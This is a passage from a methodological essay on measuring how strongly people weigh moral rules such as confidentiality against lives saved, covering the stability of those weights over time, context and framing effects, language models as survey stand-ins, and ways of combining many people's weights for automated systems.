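| Extra taboo penalty | To save more than three lives, but for money only if the gain also covers the penalty |
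| Reasons that circumstances can cancel | To save more than three lives, or for a smaller gain if the person has consented |

### Finding out who has a weight

A researcher has to compare the descriptions for each person to decide which one fits. This takes perhaps 20 questions per person, with stakes that go well past the point where most people switch. The researcher uses some of each person's answers to fit a logistic choice model and at least one non-compensatory model, such as a ranking or a threshold with a small chance of error. The model that best predicts the person's remaining answers is the best description of that person.

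The answers to leave out are the ones with the highest stakes, since leaving out answers at random would not work here. Suppose someone keeps the rule in 16 questions with stakes from 1 to 20 lives. A ranking and a weight of 60 lives both predict that they will keep it in any other question in that range. If the other four questions involve 100 to 10,000 lives, the weight predicts that the person will break the rule in all four, while the ranking predicts that they will keep it.

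If someone would break a rule only when more is at stake than in any of the survey's questions, their answers will look the same as those of someone who would never break it. This matters only if the software may face a choice with higher stakes than the survey covered.

With only twenty answers, one careless click can change which model fits best. The researcher should therefore simulate respondents of each type, add realistic mistakes, and check how often the method classifies them correctly. People whose answers fit both models equally well belong in a separate category, as do those whose answers fit neither.

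The report should then give the share of refusers next to the weight for everyone else. In the invented survey at the start of this section, 40% never broke the rule and the rest had an exchange rate of about three lives. These two figures are more useful to a designer than an average of seven, although they leave open how to combine finite weights with infinite ones.

### Is a refusal a value or a failure to engage?

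The case for respecting refusals is that unwillingness to trade can be part of holding a value. Chorus and colleagues imagine someone who will travel for an hour to visit a friend, and who would pay €20 to avoid an hour's travel. If the friend offered to make the trip instead for €20, most people would be offended. They understand the arithmetic, but they do not want a friendship in which such offers are made. *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making*, a thesis, likewise describes people with protected values as unwilling rather than unable to trade. A procedure that presses them until they name a number would be measuring a trade-off they reject.

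Many refusals, however, give way easily. The thesis quotes Baron and Leshner (2000), who describe protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held". They found that fewer people insisted on a protected value when the violation was smaller or less likely. Refusing to answer also doesn't remove the trade-off. If nobody opens the dam, 20 species die out. *In Favor of Clear Thinking* (2010), a reply to a paper on the relative merits of cost-benefit analysis and moral rules, argues more broadly that a wise cost-benefit analysis can include moral rules. It warns that adopting the original paper's conclusions wholesale could be dangerous.

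When people give up a refusal to trade, this is weaker evidence against the refusal than it looks, because rhetoric can persuade them as well as reasons can. Chorus and colleagues describe a survey by Tetlock about a government that spends $100 million less on cleaning up hazardous waste, so that the programme saves 200 lives instead of 400. Support ranged from 35% to 72% depending on the wording. It rose considerably when people were told, for example, that the government had concluded that this was morally right, although such statements contain no information about the policy. Neither a refusal that disappears under such wording nor the agreement that replaces it is much evidence of the person's considered view.

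It therefore seems best to ask refusers again, in neutral words, after telling them who would be worse off if the rule were kept, and how. They should also be able to say that they object to the question or do not believe the scenario. If they understand the consequences of keeping the rule and still refuse, their refusal is a moral answer, and a designer should record it as a constraint. The designer should treat a rejection of the scenario as missing data, because it does not yet show what the person thinks about the rule.

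Researchers should ask a follow-up question even when someone treats a rule as absolute, because software may face situations where every option breaks the rule, such as when it can keep only one of two confidences. People with protected values tend to say that such conflicts do not happen in reality. When Baron and Leshner asked them to resolve one anyway, they did so much as they resolved conflicts between other values. Someone who refuses to break a confidence to save any number of lives may still be able to say which of two betrayals is worse.

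## Testing whether the weights stay the same over time

The first of the three tests for an elicited weight is whether it stays the same over time. Checking this requires asking the same people the same questions more than once, which neither the Moral Machine nor the 2020 kidney survey did.

### How to run the test

The researcher repeats some questions within the same session and in later sessions. Shuffling the options and the facts about them makes the repeats harder to recognise. It also stops people who always pick the left-hand option from looking consistent.

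Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, set three conditions for testing stability by asking people the same question twice. Nothing relevant may change in between, people must not remember the earlier question, and the answers of those who drop out must be as stable as the answers of those who stay. A long gap makes people more likely to forget the question, but it also leaves more time for events to change their minds. Short gaps work surprisingly well for complicated questions. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated questions moments apart, and none of their 9,472 respondents reported noticing the repetition.

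Response stability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated question that match their most common answer. With two options, it runs from 50% to 100%. To measure model stability, the researcher fits a separate model to each session and checks how often the models make the same prediction about new cases.

The stability of a person's answers can differ from the stability of their indifference point. Someone who always keeps the rule when breaking it would save two lives, always breaks it to save four, and wavers at three gives unstable answers, but their indifference point may never move.

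### Repeated choices about kidneys

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies, which recruited 30 and 82 people. Participants chose which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six of these pairs were the same every time, three meant to be easy and three meant to be controversial. The results come from the participants who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

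On the easy pairs, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the four pairs that strongly divided participants, people departed from their usual answer 10% to 14% of the time. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10–18% for controversial cases. In the larger study, 47 of the 52 people changed their answer to a repeated pair at least once.

People contradict themselves more often than these figures suggest. Someone who departs from their usual answer 14% of the time will give conflicting answers on two randomly chosen occasions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

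Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause of the instability, which depended more on how close the two patients' scores were under the person's own fitted weights. When the larger study asked people to confirm each choice, they changed it in under 2% of cases. On one controversial pair, the unusual answers took an average of 13.7 seconds and the usual ones 9.1 seconds.

Models fitted to different sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73% to 75%. People therefore seem to agree with themselves only slightly more than with other people, though the comparison is uneven because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so contained less noise.

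Fitting a model to only 60 answers also causes some disagreement. When Boerstler and colleagues simulated people who always followed one ranking of the facts, the session models agreed on about 88% of pairs, compared with 80% for real people. Boerstler and colleagues take this gap as evidence that real people change how they decide. However, the simulated people never made a mistake, so random errors around fixed weights could also produce the gap. A fairer simulation would include as many unstable answers as real people gave.

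In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study that gave eight facts about each patient and held sessions about 45 hours apart. The 404 people who completed at least three valid sessions changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Session models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

Keswani and colleagues also tested how well AI models could predict each person's choices. They compared people who were below the median on both kinds of stability with people who were above it on both. Models trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. For a language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points. Some gap is inevitable, because no model can predict random answers. But for the unstable group, models trained on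 the first, third or fourth session also became less accurate as people answered more questions after that session, which is better evidence of real change.

### Repeated judgments about killing one to save five

The six dilemmas in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) directly test a conflict between a rule and an outcome, unlike kidney choices, which compare two patients. In each dilemma, someone could cause one death to save five people. The 288 participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should cause the death, then rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed.

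On average, 14% of the judgments switched sides, ranging from 8% in a dilemma about organ transplants to 20% in the least stable dilemma. Almost half of the participants (46%) never switched. The 14% compares two answers, so the comparable kidney figure is closer to 24% than to 14%. This difference doesn't prove that people's judgments about killing are more stable than their judgments about kidneys, because the scale had a midpoint for undecided people and some of the dilemmas may have been easy.

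The number of lives saved was always five, so the study can't show whether anyone's trade-off weight changed. Someone whose threshold rose from two lives to four would have given the same answer both times.

Other moral judgments may be about as unstable. Rehren's *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* found that, on three measures, judgments about dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two general moral questionnaires.

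### What noise does to an exchange rate

Clayton and colleagues repeated eight published conjoint surveys in political science and asked each respondent one question twice. People chose the same option 77% of the time on average. If every answer has the same chance τ of being the opposite of what the person prefers, two answers agree with probability

1 − 2τ(1 − τ)

An agreement rate of 77% therefore gives a τ of about 13%. Such errors multiply every average marginal component effect (AMCE) by 1 − 2τ, here about 0.73. A true effect of −0.20 would appear as −0.15, and dividing the estimate by 0.73 corrects it. The ratio of two effects stays the same because both shrink by the same factor.

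The effect on an exchange rate depends on the kind of error. The table gives the share of people in the invented survey who would break the rule at each stake, and shows what happens if a fifth of the answers are coin flips, or if a fifth keep the rule by default:

| Answers | 1 life | 3 lives | 5 lives | Weight per life | Weight per violation | Lives per violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
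| No noise | 27% | 50% | 73% | 0.50 | 1.49 | 3.0 |
| A fifth are coin flips | 32% | 50% | 68% | 0.39 | 1.16 | 3.0 |
| A fifth keep the rule by default | 22% | 40% | 58% | 0.40 | 1.66 | 4.1 |

Random answers pull the percentages toward 50%, so both weights shrink by about 22% and the exchange rate stays at three. The estimate becomes less precise, and the survey needs about one and a half times as many answers to compensate. Answers that follow the rule by default lower every percentage, which raises the model's estimate of the penalty for breaking the rule. If a fifth of the answers broke the rule by default instead, the rate would fall to about 1.9.

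The coin flips are harmless here only because the stakes are centred on the true rate of three. If the survey asked about five, seven and nine lives instead, the same flips would lower the fitted rate to about two. Attentive respondents would mostly break the rule at those stakes, so nearly all the errors would be in the same direction.

Clayton and colleagues found no evidence of one-sided errors in their surveys, but those covered choices such as political candidates and housing developments, where neither option is a natural default. In a moral dilemma, undecided people can do nothing, which often means keeping the rule. Clayton and colleagues also found that reliability hardly varied with the content of a realistic question, whereas in the kidney studies it differed greatly between easy and hard pairs. A survey of rule weights should therefore repeat questions at several levels of stakes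 instead of assuming one error rate.

Researchers can use very easy questions to tell which kind of error is present. When breaking the rule would save nobody, about 10% of people would still choose to break it if a fifth of answers were coin flips, but nobody would if the errors came from defaulting to the rule.

At a thousand lives, about 20% of people would keep the rule if everyone defaulted to it at random on a fifth of their answers, or if about 20% of people were absolutists. Asking the question twice separates the two explanations. Absolutists will keep the rule both times, but random defaulting will lead 32% of people to contradict themselves.

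### The most informative questions are the least stable

Let p be the probability that a person breaks the rule in a given question. In the logistic choice model, the information an answer gives about the person's indifference point is proportional to p(1 − p). If the question is asked twice and the answers are independent, they conflict with probability 2p(1 − p). Both quantities are highest at the indifference point, where p is 50% and half of all repeated answers conflict. When p is 95%, fewer than 10% conflict, but each answer is about a fifth as informative.

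Boerstler and colleagues note that to learn how someone decides, researchers need answers to the questions on which that person wavers most. Dropping these questions makes the reported stability higher but loses much of the evidence about the weight. It is better to keep them and test whether the indifference point itself has moved.

Detecting a change in someone's weights takes many answers. Suppose someone has the weights from the invented survey and answers 60 questions per session, 20 at each of the three stakes. Their exchange rate would have a standard error of about 0.56 lives, and the difference between two sessions would have a standard error of about 0.79. A change smaller than about one and a half lives would not be statistically significant, so researchers would usually miss a shift from three lives to four. With 100 people who share the same weights, they could detect a shift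 of about 0.15 lives. Researchers can therefore track a group's average much more easily than one person's weight.

The kidney sessions also had 60 questions, but spread them over four to eight facts about each patient, so it isn't surprising that models fitted to single sessions disagreed.

### Has the person changed their mind?

A change of mind should usually last, unlike a random error. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested this by asking 241 of their participants to judge the dilemmas a third time, about a week later. A person who had switched sides on a dilemma between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of switching again. We would expect this if some people were nearly indifferent and answered partly at random.

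Participants also reported whether they had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them with others. About 16% said they had, and they made under a fifth of the switches. People who scored higher on a measure of open-minded thinking were no more likely to switch. Self-reports can be wrong, and the study gave participants no new arguments, but these results suggest that most of the switches were noise.

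People's answers seem no less consistent after a week than after a few moments, which supports the same conclusion. In another survey by Clayton and colleagues, people who repeated conjoint questions after about a week gave the same answer 79.5% of the time, compared with 77% for repeats moments apart, although the surveys covered different topics. Jenke and King found that 23% of answers changed on average across 53 surveys, most of which repeated a question within the same session. Better wording hardly reduced this rate, and they attribute much of it to randomness in how people make decisions.

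Keswani and colleagues argue that the reasons for instability differ between people. They divided participants into four groups by response stability and model stability:

| Group | People | Pattern over the sessions | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable models | 147 | Used few facts and relied more on the most important one | A settled view, or fatigue |
| Stable answers, unstable models | 49 | Began with more facts, then also simplified | A settled view, or fatigue |
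| Unstable answers, stable models | 55 | Kept using many facts in much the same way | Noise around steady weights |
| Unstable answers, unstable models | 153 | Used the most facts and changed their importance | Unformed views, or hasty answers |

A designer should follow a view that people have settled on, but not one they simplified because they were tired. Keswani and colleagues say that researchers can't distinguish the two from choices alone. Timing might help, since fatigue should build up during a 22-minute session and mostly disappear by the next one, while a settled view should persist.

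The evidence that the last group really changed its weights is weaker than it looks. Keswani and colleagues measure the change by adding up squared differences between successive sessions, so the total can never fall. Random answers would also make the fitted weights change between sessions. Repeated questions within a session could provide a baseline for this noise, because people have little time to reconsider their values in 20 minutes. If answers conflict more often between sessions than within them, momentary noise alone can't explain the difference.

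Reflection can change the weight people give a moral rule. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* reports that thinking about reasons makes people more sensitive to moral norms. People may therefore put a heavier penalty on breaking a rule in a survey that asks for careful reflection than in one that collects quick answers. Averaging the two surveys would give a weight that matches neither people's reflective judgments nor their quick ones.

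When someone's answers vary around the same indifference point, the researcher should fit one set of weights to all their sessions. If the indifference point moves and stays at its new value, the researcher can show the person their earlier and later answers and ask which they stand by, and why. I would use the later weights if the person endorses them for a reason related to the case, such as having first overlooked the harm to a third party. If the person was tired or in a hurry during the later sessions, the earlier answers may be better. Someone who can't choose between them may be indifferent, and the software should treat the options as tied or refer the decision to a human.

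### How often to ask again

For simple choices with an obvious answer, one session may be enough. Boerstler and colleagues also accept a single session when 80–90% stability is enough, but not for decisions as serious as who gets a kidney. Measuring rule weights takes more than one session because the weights depend on the hard cases.

The evidence supports holding at least three sessions, about a week apart, because two can show that an answer changed but not whether the change lasted. Each session should repeat a few questions near the expected indifference point and a few very easy ones, with other questions in between. Repeating a question also reduces error. If someone departs from their usual answer 14% of the time, the majority of three independent answers will differ from it only about 5% of the time. The weights should still be estimated from all the answers, because the majority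 answer alone doesn't show how close the choice was.

Simply giving a model information about how stable each person's choices are probably won't make its predictions much more accurate. When Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues added this information to models trained on repeated kidney-allocation choices, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in either direction (*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, 2024).

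Researchers also need to recruit many more people than they expect to keep. Only 404 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks in the larger kidney study had three valid sessions. If the people whose answers change most drop out, the weights will look steadier than they are. Researchers can check for this by comparing how consistently those who left and those who stayed answered repeated questions in the first session.

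None of these studies of moral choices lasted much longer than three weeks, so a designer can't use them to decide whether to repeat the survey every six months or every five years. The right interval may also differ between rules. Luttrell and Togans (2021) analysed five longitudinal studies covering 19 topics and found that people's attitudes were more stable when they saw them as more of a moral matter, though the effect varied by topic. A designer could start by asking a small group again after three months and a year, then lengthen or shorten the interval depending on how far the indifference point has moved. Each round should include some new people, because practice may have changed how the others decide.

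Major events are a reason to repeat a survey sooner than planned. *Stability of preferences in longitudinal stated preference surveys* (2026), on COVID-19 vaccines in nine countries, warns that important outside changes can make a survey's results depend on its timing. A weight for medical confidentiality measured before an epidemic might need checking again during one, even if it had been stable for years.

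## Testing whether the weights carry over to other situations

A weight can stay the same for years and still fail the second test, independence of context, by producing wrong answers in situations the survey did not cover.

A different judgment in a new context isn't always evidence against the weight. If a patient agrees that her doctor may tell her sister about a diagnosis, the penalty for telling the sister should fall, just as consent to the war changed how much respondents valued civilians' lives in the wartime dilemma. But if the only change is that the question about the sister comes second in the survey instead of first, the penalty should stay the same.

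People disagree about which changes in a situation are morally relevant. Many think a parent may break a law to help their own child but not to help a stranger, while others think morality should be impartial. An AI assistant has no family of its own, so a lower penalty for breaking rules to help family would in practice favour its user's relatives over everyone else's.

Philosophers also disagree about whether it matters who is acting. Nadelhoffer and Feltz found that 90% of people thought it permissible for John to divert the trolley, but only 65% thought it permissible to do so themselves. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong considers the difference between the two cases irrelevant. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that the cases do differ, because respondents know their own motives and abilities but not John's.

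Survey answers can't settle disputes over which changes to a situation are relevant. A designer should therefore classify each change as relevant, irrelevant or disputed before seeing the results, to avoid dismissing an inconvenient effect as irrelevant afterward.

### Closeness, suffering and stated benefits

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) asked 132 people about 20 scenarios in which someone could break a moral rule for a good reason. In one scenario, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. A second version adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. A third describes the hostages' terrified screams, and in a fourth the hostages are the respondent's family. Each person saw one version of each scenario.

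| Version | Chose to break the rule | Increase in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 56.8% | |
| Benefits spelled out | 65% | 8.3 (4 to 13) |
| Vivid suffering | 67% | 10.5 (4 to 18) |
| Someone close to the respondent | 69% | 12.2 (5 to 19) |

All three changes made people more willing to break the rule, but the intervals overlap too much to show which change mattered most.

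Converting these percentages into an exchange rate requires knowing how strongly people respond to the number of lives saved, which the survey did not vary. Suppose each extra life adds 0.5 to the log-odds of breaking the rule, as in the invented survey, and the exchange rate is three lives per violation. Going from 56.8% to 69% raises the log-odds by 0.53, from 0.27 to 0.80. That increase is worth about one life (0.53 / 0.5), so the exchange rate falls to about two lives when the person is close. Given the interval for the increase, the new rate could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.6 lives. If each life added only 0.25, closeness would be worth two lives and the rate would fall to about one.

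A designer also has to decide where each change belongs in the blended objective. Preventing further crimes is an additional benefit, so it should raise the outcome score S. Lowering the rule weight as well would count that benefit twice. The screams are harder to place. Respondents may infer from them that the hostages are suffering more than they had assumed, which also belongs in S, or the screams may only draw attention to suffering that was already obvious.

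The sample was mostly young (72% were under 35) and European (86%), and Sauter and Schirmer told participants to go with their gut feeling. They did not test any morally irrelevant changes, so their survey can't show how much of a 12-point increase a trivial rewording might have produced.

### Changes that should make no difference

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) tested a trivial rewording in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*. They described the results of the same choices either as people being saved or as people being killed. On average, people agreed with diverting the trolley when they read the "save" wording (0.65 on a scale from −5 to 5) and disagreed when they read the "kill" wording (−0.78).

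*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments of this kind, with 49,564 participants. When different people saw the two wordings, their moral judgments differed by an average of 0.50 standard deviations. Small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing from the published literature, and correcting for this reduced the estimate to 0.22.

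A standard conversion multiplies such a figure by 1.81 to give a difference in log-odds, which here is 0.40. At 0.5 log-odds per life, the wording has the same effect as about 0.8 lives, nearly as much as closeness in the 2026 survey. The comparison is rough because most of the experiments used a disease-outbreak problem, or a variation on it, in which people choose between a certain result and a gamble and nobody has to break a rule. Still, a designer who finds a shift of one life between two contexts should first check that the questions used the same wording.

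The order in which people see cases also affects their judgments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. Participants rated diverting the trolley on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. The average rating was 3.2 when this case came first and 4.2 when it followed a case in which someone pushes a man in front of the trolley or drops him through a trapdoor.

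The philosophers were as susceptible to order and wording effects as the other participants. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also gave them the disease problem and a similar one about a nuclear accident. On whichever problem they saw first, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described how many people would die, and 32% did when the options described how many would be saved. Half of all participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were encouraged to consider other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long to answer the trolley cases, but neither effect shrank. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems were no less susceptible. Hiring ethicists as respondents, or telling ordinary respondents to think carefully, is therefore unlikely to remove these effects.

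One defence of the respondents is that they may have read "200 people will be saved" as *at least* 200, which would make the certain option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the wording should then have had the same effect in the second problem, but answers moved closer to 50% after people had seen a similar problem with the opposite wording.

#### How many people change their answer?

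The order in which people see versions of a scenario can affect whether they think the closeness of a relationship matters. In an experiment by Haidt and Baron that Demaree-Cotton describes, a man lies about a defect in a car he is selling. When the buyer was a stranger in the first version and a friend in the last, 88% of people rated lying to the friend as worse. When the order was reversed, 66% did.

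Demaree-Cotton interprets the 22-point difference to mean that 22% of people would have judged differently in the other order. By the same method, about 80% of judgments would have stayed the same across the studies with significant effects, which Demaree-Cotton considers probably good enough to give moral intuitions some initial justification. McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between two groups doesn't show how many individuals would change. In the car experiment, some people might switch from "worse" to "not worse" and others the opposite way, so anywhere from 22% to 46% of people could change given the two percentages. Only the net change of 22 points matters for a group's average weight, but a designer who wants a separate weight for each person needs to ask the same people in both orders.

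#### Foreign languages and other countries

In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) gave trolley problems to 725 people in either their native language or a foreign one. In the native language, 18% would push a man off a footbridge to save five people, compared with 44% in the foreign language. When they could divert the trolley with a switch instead, 81% would do so in the native language and 80% in the foreign one. Confused readers answering at random can't explain both results, because random answers would also have moved the foreign-language figure for the switch toward 50%.

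Later evidence makes the effect look much smaller. Gawronski and Ng cite a meta-analysis that found it only in dilemmas with direct physical contact, and even there it was very small. The cause is also uncertain. Costa and colleagues think that a foreign language weakens emotional reactions. But *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* (Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian, 2015) found weaker emotions in both the footbridge and switch dilemmas, while judgments changed only in the footbridge dilemma. Geipel and colleagues suggest that a foreign language makes moral norms harder to recall. If so, an international survey in English would slightly underestimate the rule weights of people who learned English later, and researchers might mistake this for a cultural difference. Asking people in their native language avoids the problem.

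Some irrelevant conditions seem not to affect moral judgments. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016) put people under time pressure or gave them a distracting mental task while they judged four dilemmas. Neither changed the judgments in experiments with over 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States.

Bago and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test, repeating trolley experiments in 45 countries. In every group of countries, people were less willing to accept the sacrifice when the actor had to use personal force, such as pushing the victim. A rule's weight estimated from push cases would therefore probably be too high for switch cases almost anywhere. But the agreement between countries doesn't show that physical force is morally relevant, since people everywhere could share a bias. Switch cases are probably the better guide for a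 system that acts through software and never touches anyone.

### A transfer test

The most direct way to find out whether a weight carries over is to use it to predict answers in another domain. Suppose researchers ask people whether to reveal a medical secret to save lives, and then ask the same question about a business secret, such as a company's knowledge of a dangerous defect:

| Extra lives saved | Reveal the medical secret | Reveal the business secret |
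|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 73% |
| 5 | 73% | 88% |

The medical answers give the same weights as before, 0.5 per life and 1.5 per violation. The business answers also give 0.5 per life but only 0.5 per violation. Keeping a medical secret therefore counts as much as saving three lives, while keeping a business secret counts as much as saving one. Software with the medical weights would keep a business secret when revealing it would save two people, even though most respondents would reveal it.

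The researchers should fit the business weights to half of the business answers and use the other half to test both the business and the medical weights. Otherwise the business weights would have an unfair advantage, because they would be tested on the same answers they were fitted to. In this example, the business weights predict about 70% of the remaining answers correctly and the medical weights about 63%. The gap is only seven points even though one exchange rate is three times the other, so a small difference in accuracy doesn't mean that the weights are similar.

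The test can miss the failure completely if the stakes are poorly chosen. If all the questions involved five, seven or nine lives, both sets of weights would predict that people reveal every secret, so they would be equally accurate. The test needs questions between the two indifference points, here at two lives. It should also compare the exchange rates and the predicted percentages. With a standard error of 0.25 lives for each rate and different people in each domain, the researchers could detect a difference of about 0.7 lives.

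If the medical weights predict choices poorly in a new domain, researchers can refit only the penalty for breaking the rule and keep the weight per life. If this restores the accuracy, the rule probably matters less in the new domain. If both weights have shrunk in proportion, the exchange rate between them still holds, and people may have answered the new questions less carefully.

The order and wording of questions can change people's answers, so half of the respondents should see the business questions first, and the researchers should reword some of the medical questions without changing their meaning. If rewording alone changes the exchange rate by one life, a one-life difference between medical and business secrets is not good evidence that people value them differently.

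### What to do when a weight does not carry over

The most cautious remedy is to use the weight only in the domain where researchers measured it. The software then has to detect when it has left that domain, and it needs a fallback, such as asking a human. The boundaries between domains are also unclear, since an employee's illness, for example, can be both a medical secret and a business secret. If the domains are narrow, each needs its own survey, and the software will often have no weight to use.

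Another option is to make the penalty depend on named features of the case:

w = w₀ + d₁z₁ + d₂z₂ + …

Here w₀ is the penalty in the base case, each z is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and each d is how much that feature changes the penalty. If the outcome score counts lives, w₀ might be 3, and the penalty might fall by 1 when the person who benefits is close and by 2 when the owner of the secret has consented. If both are true, the penalty is zero. But adding the changes assumes that closeness matters as much with consent as without it. Five such features have 32 combinations, so testing that assumption takes a large survey. Sauter and Schirmer changed only one thing at a time, so we can't tell from their results how the changes combine.

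Every feature in the formula also needs a moral justification. Including closeness, for example, assumes that partiality towards kin is justified, which is disputed. In practice, users can lie about the features. If an assistant breaks rules more readily when a user's brother is in agony, some users will falsely claim that theirs is.

When a change is irrelevant, researchers can average over the versions. Randomising the order of the questions is easy and stops one order from affecting everyone. Averaging over wordings is less satisfactory, because the result depends partly on which wordings the researcher chooses. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble with the "die" wording and 32% with the "save" wording. The average is about 56%, but it would be about 67% with three "die" wordings for every "save" wording. It may be better to show people both wordings, point out any conflict between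 their answers, and ask which answer they stand by. Averaging over a *relevant* feature is a mistake, since a single penalty for cases with and without consent would be too high for one and too low for the other.

### Language models as stand-in respondents

Testing many contexts requires many answers, which language models can supply cheaply. Before using models in place of people, a designer should check that the models respond to context as people do. Sauter and Schirmer tested this with 22 models.

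They first checked whether each model agreed with the human majority on the 20 base cases, counting close votes as a separate category. They then used a correlation to test whether the changes that moved people most in a given scenario also moved the model most. A correlation of 1 would mean a model and the people ranked the scenarios in the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Model | Agreement on base cases | Correlation for benefits | Correlation for suffering | Correlation for closeness |
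|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

OpenHermes agreed with people on only about a third of the base cases, but it followed their reactions to stated benefits and suffering better than GPT-4.1 did. So a model that agrees with people on base cases may not be able to stand in for them when the context changes.

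The low correlations are weaker evidence that the models respond differently from people. Only about 33 people answered each version of each scenario, so chance alone would make the measured human shifts vary by about 11 percentage points between scenarios. The measured shifts for stated benefits varied by about that much, so even a perfect copy of human judgment could not have matched them well. A larger human survey would give the models a fairer test.

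The average shifts are more reliable, and they differ between people and models. People reacted most to closeness, while most models reacted most to stated benefits. Closeness raised rule-breaking by 12.2 points among people, compared with about 5 points for open models and 6 for closed ones on a larger set of scenarios. A designer who relied on these models would probably underestimate how much closeness matters to people.

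Models are also sensitive to changes that should not matter. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using six sets of examples that ranged from severe to mild. Reversing the order of the two violations changed the model's ranking of moral principles, or whether it had a consistent ranking, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and example set. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, but its results stayed the same for only three of the six sets.

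Averaging concealed this instability. When Wasson and colleagues combined each model's answers, four of the five models seemed to rank violations consistently, much as most people do, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, however, the combined ranking did not match the ranking from any single set. A designer who saw only the averages might conclude that these models were good substitutes for human respondents.

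The models in both studies answered without step-by-step reasoning. Sauter and Schirmer also turned reasoning on for two models and found that it changed little, but newer models may behave differently. For now, models are more useful for preparing a survey than for answering it. They can draft different versions of a question and flag those where a small change in wording reverses the answer. Researchers can then spend their budget for human respondents on the contexts that seem most likely to change the weight.

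## Combining different people's weights and deciding whether they have authority

Different people will have different weights, even if each person's weight is stable and carries over to new situations. Software that acts for everyone usually needs a single weight, so somebody has to decide how to combine people's weights.

Suppose 40% of people would break a confidence to save one life, another 35% would do so only to save four or more, and 25% never would. The mean threshold is undefined because "never" is not a number. The median is four because, when people are ranked by threshold, the middle person is in the second group.

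A researcher who still wants a mean has to decide how to count the people who answered "never". Leaving them out gives a mean of 2.4 lives, which matches no one's actual threshold. Recording "never" as a large number gives a mean that depends almost entirely on the number the researcher picked.

A more careful approach gives each person two weights, one per life and one per violation, and rescales each pair so that the squares of the two weights add up to 1. Someone who never breaks the rule then has a weight of 0 per life and 1 per violation, so the average across people is finite. But the answer changes if the researcher counts lives in hundreds instead of individually, because the rescaling then shrinks different people's weights by different amounts.

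| Method | Lives needed to break the confidence |
|---|---|
| Mean, leaving out people who refuse | 2.4 |
| Mean, recording "never" as 100 lives | 26.8 |
| Mean, recording "never" as 1,000 lives | 251.8 |
| Average of rescaled weights, counting single lives | 2.4 |
| Average of rescaled weights, counting hundreds of lives | 35.7 |
| Median | 4 |
| Majority vote on each case | 4 |

The median avoids these problems. It needs no number for "never", and if more than half of the people would never break the confidence, it would become an absolute ban. It also matches a majority vote on each case. At one life, 60% would keep the confidence, and at four lives, 75% would break it. But the median can jump. If the first group grew from 40% to 51%, the median would fall from four lives to one, although only 11% of people had changed their minds.

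Medians and votes can give different results when an action breaks two rules. Suppose three people weigh confidentiality and honesty in lives. The first gives each rule a weight of 1, the second gives confidentiality 1 and honesty 6, and the third gives confidentiality 6 and honesty 1. The median is 1 for each rule, so software using the medians would betray a confidence and lie about it to save three lives. The second and third people would not do this to save fewer than seven, so a majority would vote against it.

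### Letting models of people vote

Voting on each case respects such views better, but there is no time to hold a vote in the half second before a crash. As a substitute, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed fitting a separate set of weights to each of 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website, then averaging them. In an emergency where no option is safe or settled by law, a self-driving car would choose the one that scores highest under the average weights.

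They justify this with a theorem. If one set of weights plus random error describes the whole population, then almost every common voting rule would place the top-scoring option first or tied for first. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the result to other definitions of one option beating another, including majority preference. It also warns that the process must not reward people for lying about their preferences or voting several times.

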